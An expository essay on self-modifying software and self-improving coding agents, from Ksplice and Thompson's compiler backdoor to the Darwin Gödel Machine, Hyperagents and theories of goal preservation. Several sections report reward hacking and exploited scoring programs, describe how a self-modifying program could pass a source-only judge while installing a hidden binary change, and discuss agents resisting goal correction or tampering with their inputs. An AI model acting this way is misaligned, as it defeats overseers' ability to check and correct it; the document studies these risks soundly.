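*Ksplice* (Arnold and Kaashoek, 2009) describes a system that repairs the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, while it runs. Ksplice loads the new version of a function into unused memory, then stops all the processors for about 0.7 milliseconds. If no thread, or separate line of execution, is inside the old function or due to return to it, Ksplice writes a jump to the new version at the start of the old one. Otherwise it waits briefly and tries again, and after several failures it gives up.

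Ksplice compiles the kernel with and without a patch and compares the machine code to find which functions the patch affects. The source code doesn't reliably show this because compilers often copy a short function into the functions that call it. Of the 64 patches evaluated, 20 changed a function that the compiler had copied this way, but only 4 changed one that the source code marked for copying. An old copy left in place could corrupt data. Ksplice also compares the kernel in memory with the expected one and cancels the update if they don't match.

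The 64 patches fixed all the documented Linux vulnerabilities from May 2005 to May 2008 that affected 32-bit x86 processors and could do more than deny service. Ksplice applied 56 of them without any new code. The other 8 needed 1 to 48 extra lines each, averaging about 17, because they changed data structures. Seven changed a structure's initial contents and one added a field, so a programmer had to write code to update the records that already existed, for instance by going through a list of them in memory.

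The patched kernels passed a stress test. Arnold and Kaashoek also found working attacks for four of the vulnerabilities, and all four attacks failed after the update.

These results are about small repairs. Of the 64 patches, 53 changed 15 lines or fewer. A rewrite that reorganised the kernel's data would need much more conversion code. A person also had to check whether each patch changed the meaning of any data, though this usually took a few minutes at most.

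Ksplice cannot automatically replace the main function of the scheduler, which decides what runs next. Sleeping threads wait inside that function, so it is always in use. A programmer who understands the code can still replace it by hand.

### Erlang's replaceable and unreplaceable parts

Ksplice works on a kernel that was not designed for live updates. Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, has live updating built in. According to Erlang/OTP's *Code Loading*, two versions of a module can run side by side. A process moves to the new version when it makes a call that includes the module's name. If a third version is loaded, the system deletes the oldest and terminates any process still running it.

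OTP, the standard set of libraries for Erlang, can also convert data. Its *Appup Cookbook* gives the example of a server that allocates channels. The old version stores only the available channels, and the new one also counts requests. During the update, the system suspends the server, calls a conversion function that adds a counter set to 0, and resumes the server. The same function can remove the counter if the operator goes back to the old version. A second upgrade would then start counting from 0 again, because the old format has no place for the count.

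How an update takes effect depends on what has changed:

| What changes | How the new version takes over |
|---|---|
| A module that keeps the same data format | The system loads it while everything runs |
| A module with a new data format | Affected processes pause, convert their data and resume |
| The structure of a whole application | That application restarts |
| The runtime system or a core library | The whole runtime system restarts |

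The core libraries are Kernel, STDLIB and SASL. STDLIB contains the general code for servers, and programmers plug their own modules into it. Those modules can change while the system runs, but the general code normally cannot. SASL contains the release handler, the process that installs updates, so the release handler cannot replace itself without a restart.

Erlang/OTP's *Release Handling* describes that restart. The release handler writes a temporary startup file and shuts the system down. A separate program called `heart` then starts it again with the new core and the old applications, and the startup file carries out the rest of the update. If the installation fails, the system restarts with the old release. Even after a successful installation, a restart brings back the old release unless somebody has made the new one permanent. The updater can therefore be replaced only between runs.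 Replacing it depends on `heart` and the startup code, and interrupts service.

The core libraries are also protected against accidental changes. According to the manual page that Ubuntu distributes, the system refuses to reload modules from the kernel, standard library and compiler directories. A command-line option turns this protection off, so these modules can still be replaced.

Even where a live update is possible, it may not be worth the risk. Learn You Some Erlang's *Leveling Up in The Process Quest* warns that changes to function names or data structures can crash a working system. *Release Handling* recommends small changes that stay compatible with the old version.

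### Boot code in read-only memory

A restart can replace the updater only because other code runs first. When a phone starts, its processor runs boot code from read-only memory built into the chip. This code typically checks a digital signature on the next piece of software before running it. That software checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system.

The phone's boot code is in read-only memory, so attackers cannot alter it, and every start begins with the same checks. But the manufacturer cannot repair the code either. In 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack that uses a bug in the boot code of iPhones from the 4S to the X. Apple could remove the bug from new chips but not from phones it had already sold. An attacker has to connect the phone to a computer by cable, and must repeat the attack after every restart because checkm8 cannot change the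 boot code.

Boot code guarantees how the system starts, but only if the code was correct when the factory made the chip. It blocks software that lacks the right signature, but does not otherwise limit what later software can learn or how well that software performs its task.

### Keys that approve their own replacements

Signature checks also depend on the keys. The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, allows the most trusted keys, called *root keys*, to change. Each device starts with a root file that lists these keys and sets how many of them must sign. The device accepts a new root file only if enough of the old file's keys and enough of the new file's keys have signed it.

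Suppose the first file lists keys A, B and C and requires two signatures. The owners can replace one key at a time:

| Version | Root keys | Signatures that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | None, because it comes with the device |
| 2 | B, C, D | B and C |
| 3 | C, D, E | C and D |
| 4 | D, E, F | D and E |

In each case, the two signing keys appear in both the old file and the new one, so they satisfy both requirements. By version 4, none of the original keys remains. The signatures from the new keys show that somebody can use them, so the owners cannot lock themselves out by listing keys that nobody holds. A device that has been switched off since version 1 downloads versions 2, 3 and 4 in order and checks each against the one before.

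If an attacker steals only A, the owners can remove it using B and C. An attacker who steals both A and B while version 1 is current can sign a new file that lists only their own keys, and devices that receive it will then reject the owners' updates. The specification describes safe recovery as "nearly impossible". It advises replacing the keys by some other route and assuming that malware has taken over the affected machines. Retired keys remain dangerous because someone who obtained A and B years later could deceive a device that still had version 1, if they also controlled what the device downloaded.

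Root keys are easier to repair than read-only boot code, but an attacker can also change them permanently. The signatures show who approved a file but not whether approving it was wise, so they prove less than the fidelity claim that Milawa requires for a new checker.

### A compiler that reproduces a hidden change

A program can keep a property even after every part of it has been replaced. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) demonstrated this with the compiler for the programming language C. The compiler is itself written in C, so programmers use the old compiler to translate the source code of the next one.

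In C, `\v` stands for the vertical tab, a character whose code is 11. Thompson explained how to add this symbol to a compiler that lacks it. The programmer first adds a line to the compiler's source that means "translate `\v` as 11" and compiles it. After installing the new compiler, the programmer can change the line to "translate `\v` as `\v`". The installed compiler turns the second `\v` into 11, so the next compiler also produces 11. The number is no longer in the source, but it is still in each new compiler built this way.

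Thompson then used the same method to hide a malicious change. He altered the compiler so that when it translated the Unix login program, it added a secret password that worked for every user. A second alteration made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled its own source. After compiling this version once, Thompson could remove both alterations from the source. Anyone who compiled the clean source with the altered compiler got another altered compiler.

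The hidden change can survive without any part of the compiler staying fixed. Each compilation produces a new binary, the file of machine code that runs, and programmers may eventually replace every line of source. The change survives as long as each binary recognises the source of its successor, and is lost if programmers rewrite the source so thoroughly that the binary no longer recognises it.

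A self-modifying program that writes its own source code faces the same risk. If its judge reads or tests only the source, the program can approve a successor whose source is clean and then install a binary with the hidden change. A judge that checks the machine code, as with proof-carrying code, does not have to trust the compiler.

### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, described a way to detect such changes using a second, independent compiler. Let A be the suspect binary, s its source code, and T the second compiler. We first check that A reproduces itself exactly when it compiles s. Then:

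1. Compile s with T. The result, B₁, has different machine code from A because T translates programs differently. But B₁ should behave as s prescribes.
2. Compile s with B₁. Call the result B₂.
3. Compare B₂ with A, bit by bit.

If A has not been tampered with, then A and B₁ follow the same rules for translating programs, so they turn s into the same machine code, and B₂ is identical to A. If A adds hidden code to its successors, B₂ will lack that code and the files will differ.

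The test requires compilers that always give the same output for the same input. T can be slow or have unrelated faults, but it must not contain hidden code that affects s in the same way. A difference between B₂ and A does not prove that anyone tampered with A. For example, if T translated `\v` as 12, B₂ would differ from A because the source of A does not contain the correct number.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) added a formal proof and demonstrated the method on the C compilers Tinycc and GCC and on a Lisp compiler. If the recompiled binary matches the original, the source accurately describes the binary, so nothing is hidden only in the binary. The source itself may still contain malicious code.

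In a mailing-list discussion of the dissertation, Evron (2009) pointed out that the same worry applies to every layer below the compiler, until people have to take something on "blind faith". Wheeler replied that the word "compiler" could also cover many of those components. To test them as well, the second compilation would have to run on different versions of them. An attacker would then have to compromise two independent systems in matching ways, though some trust would still be necessary.

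### A simple controller as a backup

None of these methods ensures that a new version works well. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the *Simplex architecture* to address this problem. It combines a complex component, which engineers can upgrade freely, with a simple, verified one that takes over if something goes wrong.

Sha illustrated the idea with sorting. A fast, complicated routine sorts a list first. A simple routine that engineers have proved correct then goes through the result, swapping any neighbours that are out of order, and stops after a full pass with no swaps. If the fast routine has made a mistake, the simple one finishes sorting the list.

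Sorting 1,000 items takes a good fast method at most about 9,000 comparisons, and the final check adds 999. The simple routine alone can need 499,500. An editor can replace the fast routine any number of times, without proving anything about it, and the output will still be sorted. The fast routine needs a time limit in case it never finishes, and it must move items only through a verified swap operation so that it cannot lose or alter any.

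A failed sort can always be run again, but a machine in the physical world may reach a state from which no controller can recover it. Simplex therefore checks whether the simple controller could still recover the machine, and switches to that controller before the machine leaves the set of recoverable states.

Suppose a vehicle is driving towards a wall at speed v, and the simple controller can slow it by b metres per second every second. It needs a distance of

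v²/(2b)

to stop. If b is 2 and the vehicle is travelling at 10 metres per second, that distance is 25 metres. Simplex lets the complex controller drive as it likes until the wall is 25 metres away, plus a margin for the time between checks.

The guarantee depends on the sensors, the brakes, the simple controller and the code that switches between controllers all working. It also covers only collisions with the wall, so a bad upgrade could still make the vehicle drive in circles.

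Within those limits, the complex controller can improve its route, speed and fuel use. If an upgrade let it slow by 5 metres per second every second, it could stop from the same speed in 10 metres, but Simplex would still take control at 25 metres. The vehicle could use the extra 15 metres at that speed only if engineers improved the simple controller and verified it again.

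## What do the frozen parts of today's coding agents limit?

The Simplex architecture keeps its simple controller fixed for safety. In today's self-improving coding agents, the largest fixed part is the language model. Researchers leave it unchanged mainly because training a new one takes far more computing power than rewriting the tools and prompts around it. They usually keep other parts fixed too, such as the benchmark that scores each version and the rule that picks which version to modify next. The most useful experiments let one of these parts change, keep the rest fixed, and measure the difference.

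### An improver that rewrites itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, described an early system of this kind. It starts with an *improver*, a short program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is itself a program, so STOP gives it its own code to improve. If I_t is the improver after t rounds, L is the language model and û is the score, then

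I_t = I_{t−1}(û, I_{t−1}, L).

Here û(I) is the average score of the programs that improver I produces on practice tasks, much like the score for the sorter's editor. In STOP, only the improver changes. The model, the scoring code, the practice tasks and the number of rounds stay fixed.

The main practice task was to predict labels for strings of ten bits. A label shows whether the number of 1s in certain hidden positions is odd, and some of the example labels are wrong. With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the model, the average score on new examples rose over the first few rounds. GPT-4 often rewrote the improver to keep a list of its best attempts and develop each one further. One improver from these runs also beat the original on five tasks it had not practised. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on one of these, a logic puzzle, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on another.

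With the weaker GPT-3.5, the same procedure made the improver worse on average, and only 3 of 25 runs gained at least 3%. GPT-3.5 often produced reasonable ideas but wrote code that was too simple or wrong. One strategy replaced text at random, with a small chance of changing each line, which did little harm to short programs but damaged the longer improver. The improver also got worse with a third model, Mixtral, but more slowly, because most of the changes were harmless edits, such as changes to documentation.

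GPT-3.5 started with a higher score than GPT-4, 65% against 61%, but it could not write a better improver. Eurisko had a similar problem with its control loops.

An early version of the fixed scoring code reported an accuracy of over 1,000% when a program returned its predictions in an array of an unexpected shape. Zelikman and colleagues moved the limits on computing from the improver's instructions to the fixed description of the score, because later improvers had dropped those limits.

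The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) paper does not call its method full recursive self-improvement, since the language model never changes. The process is still recursive, because each improver writes the next one.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests on coding benchmarks. Their solver and editor are the same coding agent, which can read, write and run code, including its own. An agent that gets better at programming in general should therefore get better at changing itself.

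The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. An *archive* holds this agent and every later version that can still edit code. Each of the 80 rounds has five steps:

1. A fixed rule picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and describes one improvement, in the form of a request to a software developer.
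3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents on the main benchmark attempt another 140.
5. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The score affects only how likely an agent is to become a parent later. For an agent that solves a share α of its tasks and already has n working children, the weight is

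w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

and the chance of selection is proportional to w. Suppose agent A solves 50% of tasks and has four working children, while agent B solves 30% and has none. A's weight is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 and B's is 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the rule is slightly more likely to pick B. Weak versions get a chance because they may lead to strong ones. The ancestors of the best agent include two that scored lower than their own parents.

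The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes real problems that users reported in Python projects. The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents wrote themselves tools for viewing selected lines and replacing one piece of text at a time. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

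The models did not change during a run, so these gains came from the scaffold. The request-writing step, the archive, the selection rule and the benchmarks were fixed as well.

### What happened with a fixed editor

Zhang and colleagues tested whether revising the editor helped by running a control in which the first agent made every change. They also tried two other ways of managing the archive. The Polyglot scores below come from a sample of 50 tasks, on which the first agent scored 14.0%.

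| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample | Children that could still edit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| First agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not given |
| Keeps only the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

The system gained 19 points on SWE-bench with its editor fixed, and another 11 when it could also revise the editor. The fixed-editor version made most of its progress early and then slowed down. About a third of its changes produced an agent that could still edit code, compared with half of the full system's changes, which suggests that the revised editors were better at programming.

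The comparison has weaknesses. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and the control about $10,000, so some of the gap in scores may be due to the extra spending. On the Polyglot sample, the 10-point difference amounts to five tasks. The full system averaged 40.7% over three runs on that sample, with little variation, but the control has only one score.

The version in the last row of the table could also revise its editor, but it gained only three points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. When a bad change became the newest version, the system had no better version to go back to. A revisable editor therefore helped only together with a fixed procedure that preserved older versions.

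### A better model in an old scaffold

The 50% result might suggest that the frozen model stopped the system from going further. Zhang and colleagues tested this indirectly by replacing the original model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the first and best agents.

| | First scaffold | Best scaffold found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

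The newer model did no better than the old one in the first scaffold, but it did 9.5 points better in the improved scaffold. The model and the scaffold together limit performance, and a poor scaffold can hide almost all the benefit of a better model.

The Polyglot results were less encouraging. The system had developed that scaffold with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model. The scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score only from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but gains of about one point are weak support. Much of the original gain may have come from working around o3-mini's weaknesses.

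### Errors in the benchmark

In a separate experiment with a different score, one agent got full marks without doing the intended work. A benchmark can also be wrong when nobody is exploiting it. Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had filtered its tasks to ensure that all were solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems that models often failed. It reported that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

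A judge that uses such tests is not complete. An agent that learns to solve one of these problems correctly may get no credit for it, so its lineage is less likely to continue. The faults affected both the full system and the control, so they do not explain the gap between them. But they make the 50% score a less reliable measure of how well the best agent programs.

### Making the editor rewritable

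People designed the Darwin Gödel Machine's request-writing step for coding, and the system could not change it. In *Hyperagents*, the editor is part of the program that the system rewrites. It receives the code, the earlier results and the number of rounds left, and can change anything in the code, including itself. The system cannot change the language model, the tasks, the scoring or, in the main experiments, the rule for picking parents.

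In coding, this made little difference. The score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's. The difference was larger in two other fields. In one, the agent predicted whether a conference would accept a research paper. In the other, it wrote the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. It practised on walking forward, and the final test was to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. These are median scores from five runs:

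| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The same, with its request-writing step adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Rewritable editor, kept fixed as a control | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Rewritable editor | 0.710 | 0.372 |

A fixed request-writing step designed for coding seriously limited the system on other kinds of tasks. Once people had adapted the step to those tasks, most of the disadvantage disappeared, and the remaining difference from the system with a rewritable editor was not statistically significant. Making the editor rewritable mainly saved people the work of adapting it.

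The zeros in the paper-review column exaggerate the gap. The first agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, so part of the later gain came from correcting the format. The fixed editor usually failed to make even this correction in 100 rounds. The control therefore shows the limits of a very weak editor, and a better one might have improved the agent much more without rewriting itself.

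### Did the editors really improve?

*Hyperagents* also tested whether an editor that had improved in one field worked better in another. It took agents from the runs on paper review and robot rewards and gave them a new task, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. For 50 rounds, the editor could change the solver but not itself.

With the original editor and solver, the median gain was zero. With an editor from the earlier runs and the original solver, it was 0.620. With the original editor and a solver from the earlier runs, the gain was 0.100, though the results varied widely. The benefit therefore came almost entirely from the editor, which is more direct evidence of recursive improvement than a rising benchmark score.

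The improved editors had written themselves tools to track scores and remember earlier results. According to the stored notes from one run, a change had made the agent accept 94% of papers. The next version added clear criteria for rejection.

A longer experiment, in which the editors could keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, produced a much smaller difference. Agents from the earlier runs reached 0.640 on maths grading and the original agent reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. An improved editor gave the system a head start, but there is no clear evidence that it raised the level the system could eventually reach. *Hyperagents* acknowledges that its results do not establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

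### Other systems with fewer fixed parts

Researchers have removed other restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which replaces its own functions while it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which develops new tools for itself during a task. In SICA, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the agent with the best benchmark results becomes the next editor and can change the whole codebase. The same survey lists saturation as an important negative result for SICA. The variant labeled "Always modifies the best agent so far" in the earlier table imitates SICA's approach, and it did about as badly on SWE-bench as the control with a fixed editor.

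The Huxley-Gödel Machine picks parents by the performance of all their descendants rather than by their own scores, so it assigns credit much as the success-story algorithm does. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports a proof that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of this measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real system has to estimate the value from the descendants tested so far.

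### Does a frozen model impose a ceiling?

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that a frozen model implies an eventual ceiling but not steady behaviour below it. Their argument has two premises:

- Rewriting the scaffold can let an agent make changes that it could not make before, even though the model stays the same.
- For a model with weights W, there is a maximum quality V*(W) that the agent cannot exceed with any scaffold the model is able to build.

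If the agent starts at quality V₀ and gains g₁, g₂ and so on in successive rounds, the second premise gives

g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + … ≤ V*(W) − V₀.

The gains must therefore shrink towards zero in the long run. Suppose an agent starts at 0.5 and its ceiling is 0.9. It can gain 0.1 or more in at most four rounds, but those rounds can come at any time. The agent might make no progress for a hundred rounds, then write a tool for running tests in isolation and gain 0.2 in the next round. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues worry that AI companies mostly reassess risks after training a model, and could miss a jump that comes from the scaffold.

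They describe both premises as assumptions. The ceiling follows almost immediately from the second, so the argument is only as strong as that premise. Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains must eventually shrink even if the model keeps changing. Freezing the model matters only if V*(W) is below that maximum, and nobody knows how to measure V*(W).

The ceiling for an agent that can rewrite its scaffold but not its model's weights could be very high. A scaffold is ordinary code on a universal computer, so it can include a solver that never calls the language model. In principle, even a weak model could write a version of Levin search, although it would be far too slow. The practical ceiling depends on what the model can write and test with the time and money available. An agent might also train a new model, which counts here as changing the weights. Zhang and colleagues say their approach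 could allow this but left it for future work.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% is suggestive evidence for the first premise, because only the scaffold changed. But the improved agents also made several attempts at each task, so some of the gain may have come from more reliably solving tasks that the first agent could already solve occasionally.

### What the measurements show

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured how quickly gains shrink when an agent revises its own work. The agent had four rounds to fix each of 55 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of tasks, and made 1,650 runs in all. These are the average gains in the best score so far:

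| Model | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

The gains shrink, as the argument predicts, but they would probably have shrunk anyway, because tasks the agent has already solved add no further gain to the average and the remaining tasks are harder. The results also do not test the first premise, because the agent could not rewrite its scaffold in this experiment.

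The choice of model mattered much more than an extra round. Sonnet solved 71–75% of the tasks and Haiku 29–38%, counting only fixes that passed every test. Using more agents from the same model family did not remove their shared weaknesses. On 23 of the 55 tasks, more than half of the 30 combinations of model, instructions and repeated run failed, so a majority vote would have failed too.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also examined 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at a software company. In 70% of the sessions with more than one saved change, the amount of code changed fell as the session went on. The same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions by human programmers before AI tools existed. Programmers tend to make large changes first and then polish them, and that habit could explain the AI sessions as well. The researchers acknowledge that their data show a levelling off but not its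 cause.

It proposes an experiment that could identify the cause, but nobody has run it yet. Researchers would keep the model fixed and compare four scaffolds: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search the code, and one that can write new tools and keep them. Each agent would attempt the same tasks many times, continuing even after it succeeds. If richer scaffolds solve tasks that simpler ones never solve, the first premise is right. If all the scaffolds eventually solve the same tasks, rewriting the scaffold only makes the agent more efficient, at least for scaffolds like these.

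### A judge the agent cannot rewrite

Before their experiment on SWE-bench Lite, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues tested their own scoring program on 50 fixes they knew were correct, and it rejected 23. They found the causes and rebuilt the set of tasks, but a self-improving agent scored by such a program could not have repaired it.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that clearly separates the judge from everything else. The agent cannot write to its *kernel*, which contains the scoring programs, the hidden test data, the archive and the budget. It may propose changes to any part of its *genome*, which contains the prompts, tools, stored advice and the editor's own instructions.

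The kernel accepts a change to the genome only if:

- it touches at most 12 files, all of them in the genome
- performance does not fall by more than 0.03 on either the practice tasks or a separate set of tasks
- the cost is at most 1.5 times that of the current version.

If performance rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the change for a person to review, because an improvement that large may mean something is wrong with the scoring. The cost limit applies to each change separately, so five accepted changes could multiply the cost by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6.

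The agent worked on problems whose answers a program can check, and it produced several new results in quantum information. For example, it wrote a certain quantum state as a sum of ten simpler states, when the best known method needed twelve. But we can learn little about self-improvement from these results. When the agent wrote advice for itself and tried to adopt it, the kernel rejected the change because it cost too much. Ganesan reports that his own changes to the scaffold were decisive for several results, and that the notes he updated after each session were the main way lessons carried over from one session to another.

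Locking the kernel did not make its scoring programs correct. Agents found ways to exploit lenient scoring four times, usually within a single round. In three later runs, agents chose the problem and wrote the scoring program themselves. The kernel tested each program on cases with known answers, a second agent tried to exploit the program, and a third agent that had never seen it checked the final result. None of these checks detected that one program scored worse solutions higher, an error that can occur even when a program measures every solution accurately.

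The lock applied only to the agent, so Ganesan was able to repair faults in the kernel between sessions. This is an advantage over boot code in read-only memory, but it means the judge's reliability depended on a person noticing its mistakes.

### What people still decide

People also chose the language model, the benchmark, the number of rounds and the budget before each of these systems started. They could change all of these for the next run, so a part that is frozen for 80 rounds need not be frozen for long. When a company trains a new model, it can put that model into a scaffold that agents developed around the old one, as in the test with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

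In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found that no publicly disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, although several leading companies say that AI writes most of their new code. The Infinity Machine chose its own problems in three runs, but Ganesan had already decided what kind of problem it should look for.

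It is hard to say how much these human decisions slow research. According to Sarma and colleagues, companies do not systematically report how much of their research they have automated, how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments, or how many model improvements came from an AI's ideas. People may hardly limit the pace if choosing what to work on takes a small part of the time. But if good choices are the scarce part of research, they will limit faster coding agents too, however freely those agents can rewrite themselves.

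## Do goals and safeguards survive when the rest is rewritten?

The more of its own code an agent can rewrite, the more its designers rely on the rewrites preserving the goal they gave it and the safeguards that limit how it pursues that goal. According to a well-known argument, a capable agent will keep its goal even if nothing protects it, because changing the goal would make the agent less likely to achieve the original one.

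### The argument for goal preservation

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions, and that almost all of them will protect those functions from change. The argument for this protection has four premises:

1. The system has a goal and chooses the action that it predicts will best achieve it.
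2. The system can predict how it would behave with a different goal.
3. With a different goal, it would achieve less of its present one.
4. It evaluates the change by its present goal.

If all four are true, the system rejects the change. In an example from *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), somebody tries to make a chess robot play checkers as well. The robot resists because the change would make it play less chess.

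The third premise is sometimes false. Accepting a new goal may serve the old one better than refusing and being shut down. Similarly, a system that has run out of money might accept payment to promote a company's products.

The first premise excludes a lot of self-modifying software. The sorter's goal is only in the programmer's notes, and an editor that swaps lines at random makes no predictions, so nothing in that program would prevent a change of goal. The fourth premise depends on how the designers define the value of the future.

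### Three ways to value a changed future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that takes an ordinary action at every step and can also replace its utility function or its policy for choosing actions. The agent picks whatever has the highest expected value, which its designers can define in several ways.

One of the paper's examples is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and earns points for winning. A bug in the interface lets it replace its utility function with one that always gives the maximum score. Suppose it has ten games left, earns 1 point for each win, and can make the change without losing a move. It will win 60% of the games if it keeps its current utility function, but 5% if it replaces it, because it will then have no reason to play well.

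| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to follow | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The new one | Either | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | The present one | The new one | 6 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because its new utility function will give every game the maximum score. The ignorant agent expects to keep playing as it does now however it modifies itself, so it is indifferent to the change and may corrupt its own goal by accident. Only the realistic agent has a reason to leave its goal alone, because it predicts that its successor will play badly and lose games, and it judges those losses by its current goal.

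Everitt and colleagues prove that this protection lasts. Let π₁ be the realistic agent's first policy, π_t the policy it has at step t after any number of self-modifications, and h the history up to then. If π₁ was optimal, then

Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)),

where Q₁ is the expected value of an action according to the original utility function. Every later version therefore acts as well as the first version would have done in its place.

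To see why, suppose the agent adopted a policy that would act worse than π₁ after some observation. The model gives every observation a probability above zero, so adopting this policy would have a lower expected value than keeping π₁. The agent always takes the option with the highest value, so it would not have adopted this one.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each self-modification will do. It also allows any change that does not reduce utility as measured by the original utility function, so, as with the Gödel machine, a safeguard is sure to survive only if the utility function assigns value to it. A realistic agent preserves a mistaken goal just as firmly as a good one. It resists its designers' attempts to correct the goal, and if they designed it to learn its goal gradually from experience, it may rewrite itself to stop learning.

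### An intact goal with false inputs

The realistic chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports the results, so that every game counts as a win. Its utility function would be unchanged but would receive false input.

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) gave theoretical agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its own inputs as it likes. They compared agents that seek reward, a particular goal, accurate predictions, or knowledge. The box undermined the utility functions of all but the knowledge-seeking agent, which presumably had no use for it because an agent learns nothing from inputs it chooses itself.

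Ring and Orseau also let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. They found that, under reasonable circumstances, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only task is to keep its own code intact, because the box lets it have as much reward as it likes as long as its code survives. Its program is very well preserved, but whatever its designers meant the reward to measure no longer affects what it does.

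### How small errors can grow

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that the agent always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines agents that fall slightly short of this.

Each step is worth between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts each later step by another factor of γ < 1. The total value it can expect is therefore at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Its initial plan may be worth less than the best one by a small error of up to ε.

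Suppose that by step t it has turned itself into a version that will lose δ from then on. At the start, a loss that far ahead counts as only γ^(t−1)·δ. The limit on the agent's error guarantees only that this amount is at most ε, so

δ ≤ ε/γ^(t−1),

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ). If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.1, the agent can lose 1% of the maximum at first, about 10% after 22 steps, and everything after 44. If γ is 0.99 and the initial error is again 1%, it takes about 460 steps to reach a total loss.

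Because the agent gives so little weight to the distant future, it can accept a successor that will eventually fail completely. This matters most when designers include discounting only to make planning easier but want good long-term results.

Errors in the agent's knowledge do not grow in this way. If an agent always finds the best action by its own utility function, but that function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however many times it has modified itself. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is 2% of the maximum. The agent preserves its slightly wrong goal for the same reason that a realistic agent preserves a correct one.

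In the worst case, pursuing a slightly wrong goal perfectly is safer than pursuing the right goal with small mistakes. Tětek and colleagues show that some agents come close to the worst-case bounds, but they do not claim that a typical agent would. In their model, the agent can make any change to itself at any time, and people have no way to correct it.

### Protecting a safeguard's text

Today's coding agents do not calculate the value of their own futures in this way, so their designers need another way to preserve safeguards. The Infinity Machine, for example, keeps its scoring programs in a kernel that the agent cannot write to.

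Designers of shared computers faced a similar problem fifty years ago. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force, covers machines that held classified information but also ran programs for people without the clearance to see it. The main threat was a malicious user who wrote a program to modify the operating system and bypass its security controls. Like that user, the editor of a self-modifying program has legitimate access and can write code, but it can do damage without malice.

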